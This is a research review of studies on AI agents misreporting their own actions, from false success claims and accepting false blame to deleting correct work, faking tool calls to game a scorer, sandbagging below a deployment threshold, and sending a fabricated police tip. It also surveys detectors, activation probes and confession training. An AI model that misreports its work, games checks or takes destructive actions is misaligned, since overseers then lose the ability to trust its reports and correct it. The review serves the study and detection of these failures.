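Five models did worst in the middle of the task. Of their wrong labels there, 82% to 90% were ones that applied only before the agent had changed anything. The agents may have been describing their current step rather than denying effects they had already had. Agents that mislabelled every mid-task message mostly did so in tasks with several faults. After repairing one fault, an agent has to ask the customer about the next, so "still gathering information" naturally describes what it is doing, even though it is the wrong label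 under the rules.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite pattern. Whenever it gave a wrong label after a task was complete, it chose an earlier stage. Some of these tasks ended with the agent passing the customer to a human, which the test counted as completion even though the customer's problem remained unsolved.

False claims of completion were less common but did more harm when the surrounding software relied on them. In one run, the task required a customer's connection to reach at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, but the agent declared the task done and the software stopped the run. Another agent completed its task after mislabelling both of its mid-task messages, so a good result does not show that the earlier reports were accurate. Researchers who study false success, meaning reports of completion that the recorded state contradicts, would not count that second run as a failure.

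### Accepting blame for a fault the agent did not cause

An agent can also claim an effect it never had because someone has blamed it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct and a later message falsely blames it for a problem. In one, a teammate writes that the totals in a financial program are wrong and that the fault "traces straight to your money-math change".

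The agent cannot disprove the accusation because the facts that would settle it are in an outside system it cannot access. It can find evidence that supports its work, such as the request that approved it and the history of the files. Mao and colleagues argue that the agent should therefore keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. They measured damage by running a fixed set of later events, such as connections to a website, and counting how many failed.

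| Model | Accepted the false blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 20% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17% | 23% |
| Grok-4.5 | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 69% | 60% |

The three models at the top of the table damaged the work more often than they accepted the blame. In 11.5% of runs, more than half of its damaging runs, Claude Opus 5 correctly cited the evidence for its work and then damaged the work anyway. GPT-5.6-Sol also did this when a manager blamed a certificate error on the setting that specifies which security certificate a web server uses. The agent recognised that no replacement existed and that deleting the setting would cut off secure connections to the site, but it still deleted the setting.

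Agents were especially easy to mislead when the false accusation appeared in the project's own instruction files. They accepted it and made the harmful change in 40% of those runs. Results also varied by coding tool, with Grok-4.5 damaging correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode.

Two of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, caused damage in 42% of runs without a rule requiring them to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work, and in 13% with it. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have scored perfectly. We can't tell from these results whether the rule made the agents better at judging accusations or only more stubborn. The difference matters because an agent that really has deleted the wrong directory needs to accept the blame quickly, while there is still a backup.

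This is the closest that any of these benchmarks comes to testing a causal claim, but somebody else makes the claim ("Your change made the totals wrong") and the agent only accepts or rejects it. The other benchmarks check whether the agent opened a file, disclosed a failure or named the right stage. None of them collects the causal claims that agents volunteer, such as "My deletion crashed the audit", and tests them by rerunning events without the action. The mistaken diagnosis of the silent audio system, which Yang and colleagues found among real work reports, shows that agents do make such claims on little evidence, but we have no good estimate of how often the claims are wrong.

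### Evidence from ordinary use

All the rates above come from tests that researchers designed to reveal failures, or from collections of incidents, so they don't show how often agents misreport their actions in ordinary use. Large collections of complaints don't show this either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing the person who had delegated a task to it. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent told its user that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not been updated.

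That figure is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went without problems. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those surveyed had encountered it. The users rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. People who never discover that a report was false cannot complain about it, so the most convincing false reports may be missing from the complaints.

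AI companies can examine records that users never see, and some of their disclosures cover agents' actions, the effects, and what the agents reported about them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had denied making a change it had made, and that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for its agents' behaviour.

Anthropic published a report in October 2026 on unintended actions by its own agents, some of which had affected US government agencies. Philadelphia's police department said that an Anthropic agent had sent it a fabricated tip about a murder on 18 July, during an automated test that involved randomly chosen websites. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Such cases show that a developer can fail to notice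 its own agent's effects for more than ten weeks, but not how often this happens.

### Missing information

An agent can give a false report without meaning to deceive, because it lacks the facts. This is likely in long sessions, because the software shortens the conversation when it no longer fits the context window. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, this shortening removed an instruction the user had given. It could also remove the record of an action. An agent that deleted log files early in a long session might later find them missing and honestly report that something else had removed them.

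The main agent may similarly not see all the work its subagents did, since it may receive only a summary. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents led agents to cover more files. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the Claude models misled users more often when they used subagents than when they worked alone. This is consistent with the main agent not knowing which files its subagents had skipped.

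Missing information can't explain all of these failures. The GPT models misled users in nearly all their incomplete reviews, even when they did all the reading themselves and could have checked their own tool calls. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also had the evidence for their work, and cited it, before they damaged the work in response to a false accusation.

An agent can have a record of its actions and still misreport them, because a transcript has an entry for each file the agent opened but none for a file it skipped. To find a skipped file, the agent has to compare the list of files with its own tool calls. It may write "I reviewed all the files" without making that comparison, which would be careless rather than dishonest.

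### Rewards for looking successful

Training may encourage this carelessness. If the grader sees only the final message, a model can get as much reward for convincingly claiming success as for succeeding, and may get less for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this could teach a model to claim it has finished whether or not it has.

They also describe a subtler route, in which the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them. Its claims of completion are then always true, so graders have no reason to penalise them. But a model that learned to finish the task and then say so earns the same rewards as one that learned to say it has finished whether or not it has. The two behave differently only when a task is long and tedious enough for the model to stop early.

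The best direct support for blaming the graders comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of the runs in which their review was incomplete. This doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, because admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to skipping part of a possible one. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with graders that read only the final message and one with graders that also check the tool calls. Smyth and colleagues did not attempt this.

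If agents are rewarded for apparent success, we would also expect their reporting errors to make them look good. Exaggerated claims about reviews and concealed tool failures fit this pattern, but false confessions do not. A reward for pleasing the user explains false confessions better, since it could favour "I've finished" in one conversation and "You're right, it was my fault" in another. Neither reward explains why an agent would report that it has changed nothing when it is halfway through a successful repair.

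### Knowing misstatement

Some agents may recognise the facts and still report something else. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from error by giving agents the relevant facts explicitly. They wrote 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contained only routine requirements. The other added a reason or an opportunity to mislead, such as a threat to replace the agent if it missed a deadline, or a remark that nobody would check its work beyond counting the attachments.

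False or misleading reports became more common in all nine models. In tasks that required using tools and reporting the results, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 2% to 37% and Claude Opus 5's from 9% to 36%. In long tasks where new facts arrived along the way, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to nearly 100%.

Both versions contained the same information, so missing information can't alone explain the difference in the agents' reports. The cause may not have been a wish to deceive, however. In one task, the added text said that the agent's department wanted to keep its original conclusion and not reopen the review, which an agent could take as an instruction about what to write. The language model that judged the answers also had no access to what the agents believed, and it inferred deception from the mismatch between the facts and the report. Some agents also misled often without any inducement.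 Claude Opus 5 did so in 58% of the neutral long tasks, which might reflect confusion about the changing facts as easily as dishonesty.

Forged records are harder to explain as confusion or forgetting than other false reports are. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to exploit a test's scoring. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and had tried ways of tampering with them.

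An agent could knowingly misstate what it did because training rewarded such reports, so these two explanations are compatible. It is harder to distinguish knowing misstatement from carelessness. One test is to show the agent the overlooked fact just before it reports, for example by listing the files it never opened. A careless agent should then correct itself, while an agent that misstates knowingly may not. Wang and colleagues tried something similar in scripted conversations by telling models which stage the task had reached. This did not generally fix the models' progress reports, but most of the failures in those conversations were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report, which reveal little about what the model knew.

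## Detecting and correcting false reports

Most methods for catching a false report compare it with something the agent did not write. The most direct method is to check the state of the system. If an agent tells a customer it has refunded $245, a program can look for the refund in the database.

### Comparing reports with the recorded state

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made this kind of comparison for 9,876 customer-service runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a test in which agents change bookings, handle returns and fix phone problems for simulated customers. According to the benchmark's check of the final state, agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of the runs.

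Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
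| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

About 6% of all runs ended in a false success. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often reasoned that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, while in the other two domains only the agent can change it. A second observer may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain with a second observer, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in more than one way.

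The labels can also be wrong, because the phrase patterns don't check whether the action reported in the message took place. Suppose an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone and writes, "Your booking has been cancelled." The run fails and the pattern labels it a false success, although the act claim and the state claim are both true. A person who read the full records agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels, which suggests such cases are uncommon.

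Checking only the final state can also miss an agent's false claims about what it did. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found that agents had breached procedure in 27–78% of the runs that a similar benchmark counted as successes. Some had skipped required checks or invented communications.

Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't rely on phrase patterns because its agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs, 75.8% ended with "success". This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, since the other two never wrote "fail", and leaves out runs that stopped without a status. These agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false. The models were old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

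### Why language models make poor judges

A benchmark specifies the correct final state for each task, but a company running an agent usually has no such answer key. A common substitute is a second language model that reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five of these judges on a sample of the customer-service runs.

The results use AUROC, which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

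Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of any judge, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Two judges trained to reason at length scored no higher than 0.57. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

Advani argues that confident wording misleads judges. Three judges, scoring completion from 0 to 1, rated runs with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This gap alone is weak evidence, because an admission of failure is a good reason to think that a run failed. Judges make an error when they treat a confident message as strong evidence of success.

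In a small but more direct test of the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission. Since only the closing messages were different, the new wording caused those changes.

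Wording therefore explains only some of the judges' errors. Another likely reason is that many failures look normal in the record. An agent that books the wrong flight receives an ordinary confirmation, so a judge has to notice that the flight was wrong.

### A detector that counts words

Advani also trained a much simpler detector. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives less weight to those that appear in most runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The simple detector takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

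Every false success in the training data contains a confident phrase by definition, so the detector could have simply learned the labelling rule. But when Advani removed the detector's 30 most useful words and phrases, its score barely changed. A version trained without the closing messages did nearly as well, so the rest of the run contains useful information.

The detector responds to vocabulary and never checks the state of the system. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.83. The detector rated only 10 of the 50 rewritten messages as probable false successes, although all 50 now falsely claimed success.

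Reviewing the 10% of runs that the detector ranks as most suspicious catches 72% of the false successes, and half of the reviewed runs are false alarms. Advani reports that the best judge catches only 13% at the same review rate, but the two figures aren't comparable. The judge's numbers are consistent with a test sample in which nearly half the runs were false successes, so reviewing a tenth of that sample could catch at most about a fifth of them, even with a perfect judge. The detector still has the higher AUROC, which is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

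The AppWorld comparison is less informative. Advani reports 0.95 for a detector and 0.54 for the best judge, but every run in that test had failed. A judge that correctly labeled every run a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The detector learned to separate agents that claimed success from agents that reported failure, a difference the status field already shows.

Advani recommends using the detector to choose which runs to examine, and checking the state directly when the stakes are high. This seems right, since suspicious wording is only a reason to check whether, for example, a refund was actually issued.

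### Reading the model's activations

A third source of evidence is the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent every token the model reads. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict whether an agent is about to claim a success that its record doesn't support.

At each step of a run, they take the activations for the last token the model reads before it starts to write. They then combine three parts:

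z = [h₁ ; weighted mean of hₜ₋ₖ, …, hₜ₋₁ ; hₜ]

Here h₁ comes from the first step, when the model reads the task, and hₜ comes from the current step. The middle part averages the last two or three steps and gives more weight to later ones. The semicolons mean that the three lists are joined end to end. The risk of a false report is

risk = σ(w · z + b),

where w and b are learned from labelled runs and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A simple classifier of this kind is called a probe. It can be applied at every step, so a warning can come before the agent writes its report.

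To train the probe, Xu and colleagues reused the obstructed tasks from Guo and colleagues' study of concealed tool failures and added similar tasks that agents could complete. Three small open models produced 3,210 usable runs. The agent falsely claimed success in 940, admitted failure in 839, and succeeded in 1,431. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 across the three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judge. These judges may have done better than Advani's because a broken tool often leaves an error message in the record.

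Every false report came from an obstructed task, and most of the honest ones came from tasks without an obstacle. A probe that recognised only whether a task was obstructed, and guessed otherwise, would therefore still score about 0.82. The probe's score of 0.91 shows that it detects something more, but its score for telling false reports from honest admissions on obstructed tasks alone must be lower than 0.91.

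When the risk rises above 0.5 during a run, the software interrupts the agent and prompts it to check what evidence it has obtained, whether any tool failed, and whether it has used a substitute source that it should disclose. The agent then continues its task. Before the final report is sent, the software checks the risk again and, if necessary, has the agent revise the report up to twice. Xu and colleagues tested this with three versions of the agent's instructions.

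| Model | Instructions | False reports without correction | False reports with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | report limitations honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | report limitations honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

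Both rounds of review helped. Gemma's average rate was 17.2% with full correction, 30.7% without the reviews during the run, and 35.7% without the final review.

The main experiments don't include agents that review their work regardless of the probe's score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the probe and how much from asking for a review. Xu and colleagues also count only reports that overstate success, so a report that wrongly described finished work as unfinished would not count as an error. The method needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

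### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also train a model to admit its failures, but a single reward for the whole answer may favour hiding them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the admission from the answer. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

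During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then confesses keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the confession. The scoring doesn't require advance knowledge of whether the answer broke any instructions.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might not cheat again in the confession. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more than trying to solve it. Even if the model could also trick the confession's grader half the time, admitting the cheating is the better strategy as long as that grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to exactly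 what it did.

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. Asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader more and more often. Although the same grader scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the instructions.

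Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so if it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025), the model confessed to nearly 90% of violations in some of the tests for cheating.

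In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say it had failed a particular instruction. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose because a score above 50% would stop its deployment. The trained model often admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

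Another way to find hidden misbehaviour is to read the model's written reasoning, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning. But in many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning. They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

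### Effects the model has not noticed

Nearly all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't detected. This seriously limits the use of confessions for checking reports about effects. Suppose our agent is told to free disk space without disrupting other programs. It deletes the log directory at 02:00 and finishes at 02:05, with no information about the audit. If we ask for a confession at 02:05, the agent will probably state that it followed both instructions. That answer would be honest, and a grader reading the same record would have no reason to reject it.

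The probe has the same limit, because an agent that knows nothing about the audit can't have a representation of the crash for the probe to find. A better incentive to be honest won't help either. The agent needs more information, or it needs to say what it hasn't checked. A confession could list unchecked effects under its uncertainties, such as "I did not check whether any program reads these logs."

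One way to provide more information is to describe what each tool does to the world. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has three declarations:

- **Effect:** whether the tool only calculates, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email.
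- **Repetition:** whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once.
- **Footprint:** which data it reads and which data it changes.

A program can use these declarations to check a run without a human or a language-model judge. It replays the calls and looks for irreversible actions the user had not confirmed, repeats of actions that should happen only once, and changes to data the agent had not read first.

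Footprints could also reveal the effect our agent missed. If the delete command's footprint includes the log directory, and the audit's footprint shows that it reads that directory, a program can warn that they conflict. But this works only if somebody has also declared the audit's footprint. Declaring a footprint for a general command line is harder still, because the footprint depends on the command. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that existing labels such as "read-only" are common but too coarse to specify what a call does.

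Training in the simulated office raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 53% to 99% on the kinds of task it had practised, from 52% to 81% on a harder set that included new kinds, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. On the practised tasks, the original model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and a trained version took none.

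In the shop, however, the trained model made 24 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the original model. The main training method never showed the model the declarations, so it seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before any irreversible action. Kovalenko and Redchych then wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and gave some tools new names during training, but the number of unconfirmed actions only fell to 19.

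The study provides little evidence about reports because it did not score whether the agent described its own effects honestly. A task counted as a success only if the final answer contained certain facts. Some training variants included examples, marked as mistakes to avoid, in which the agent claimed a change it had not made. Training on these and other bad examples produced no overall improvement over further training on good ones.

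Agents also overlook information they already have. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built software that detects this and sends the agent a reminder. In one run, an agent repeated the same search command three times, then switched to running tests after a reminder. Across 1,350 runs on 90 programming bugs, agents meaningfully changed their behaviour after 62% to 91% of the justified reminders about longer unproductive stretches. Short reminders worked best overall. But agents fixed about as many bugs with reminders as without them, so noticing a problem was often not enough to solve it.

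Showing an agent the actual changes, as Zhong and colleagues' file system does, may work better for reports. But that file system would not have shown the agent the audit's crash, which happened in another program two hours later. To report that effect, the agent has to check again after 04:00.

### A report on the deleted logs

Suppose the agent does look again at 04:10. It reads the scheduler's log, the job's configuration and the audit's error message. It also finds that the audit can read logs from an archive. The agent could then send its user this report:

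| Status | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Done | I deleted the log directory at 02:00. | The tool log shows the command and a reply without errors. |
| Checked | The directory is missing. | I listed the files at 04:10. |
| Checked | The 03:00 job found nothing to delete. | The scheduler's log records this. |
| Checked | The audit crashed at 04:00. | Its error message names the missing directory. |
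| Inferred | My deletion crashed the audit. | I removed the logs it needed, and the job removed nothing. |
| Inferred | If I had left the directory alone, the audit would still have crashed. | The job is set to delete the directory at 03:00. I did not test this. |
| Inferred | If I had copied the logs to the archive first, the audit would probably have run. | The audit's configuration includes the archive. I did not test this. |
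| Not checked | Other programs may also need these logs. | I looked only at the audit. |

Either inference would mislead on its own. A user who reads only that the deletion crashed the audit may forbid the agent to delete logs and expect the next audit to run, but the job will remove the directory again. If the user reads only that the audit would have crashed anyway, they may not realise that the agent removed the logs. With both statements, the user can apply either the but-for test or Halpern's definition.

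The statuses also show how to verify each line. A program can compare the first statement with the tool log and repeat most of the checks. Testing the inferences would require replaying the night's events on a restored copy of the server.

An agent can write "checked" without having checked anything. The surrounding software should therefore fill in the first four rows from its own records, or at least link each row to the relevant log entry. The agent would then write only its inferences and a list of what it didn't check.

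Even at 02:05, before it knew about the audit, the agent could have written, "I deleted the log directory. I have not checked whether any program needs it." An operator who knew about the audit would then have had almost two hours to pause the job and restore the logs from a backup.
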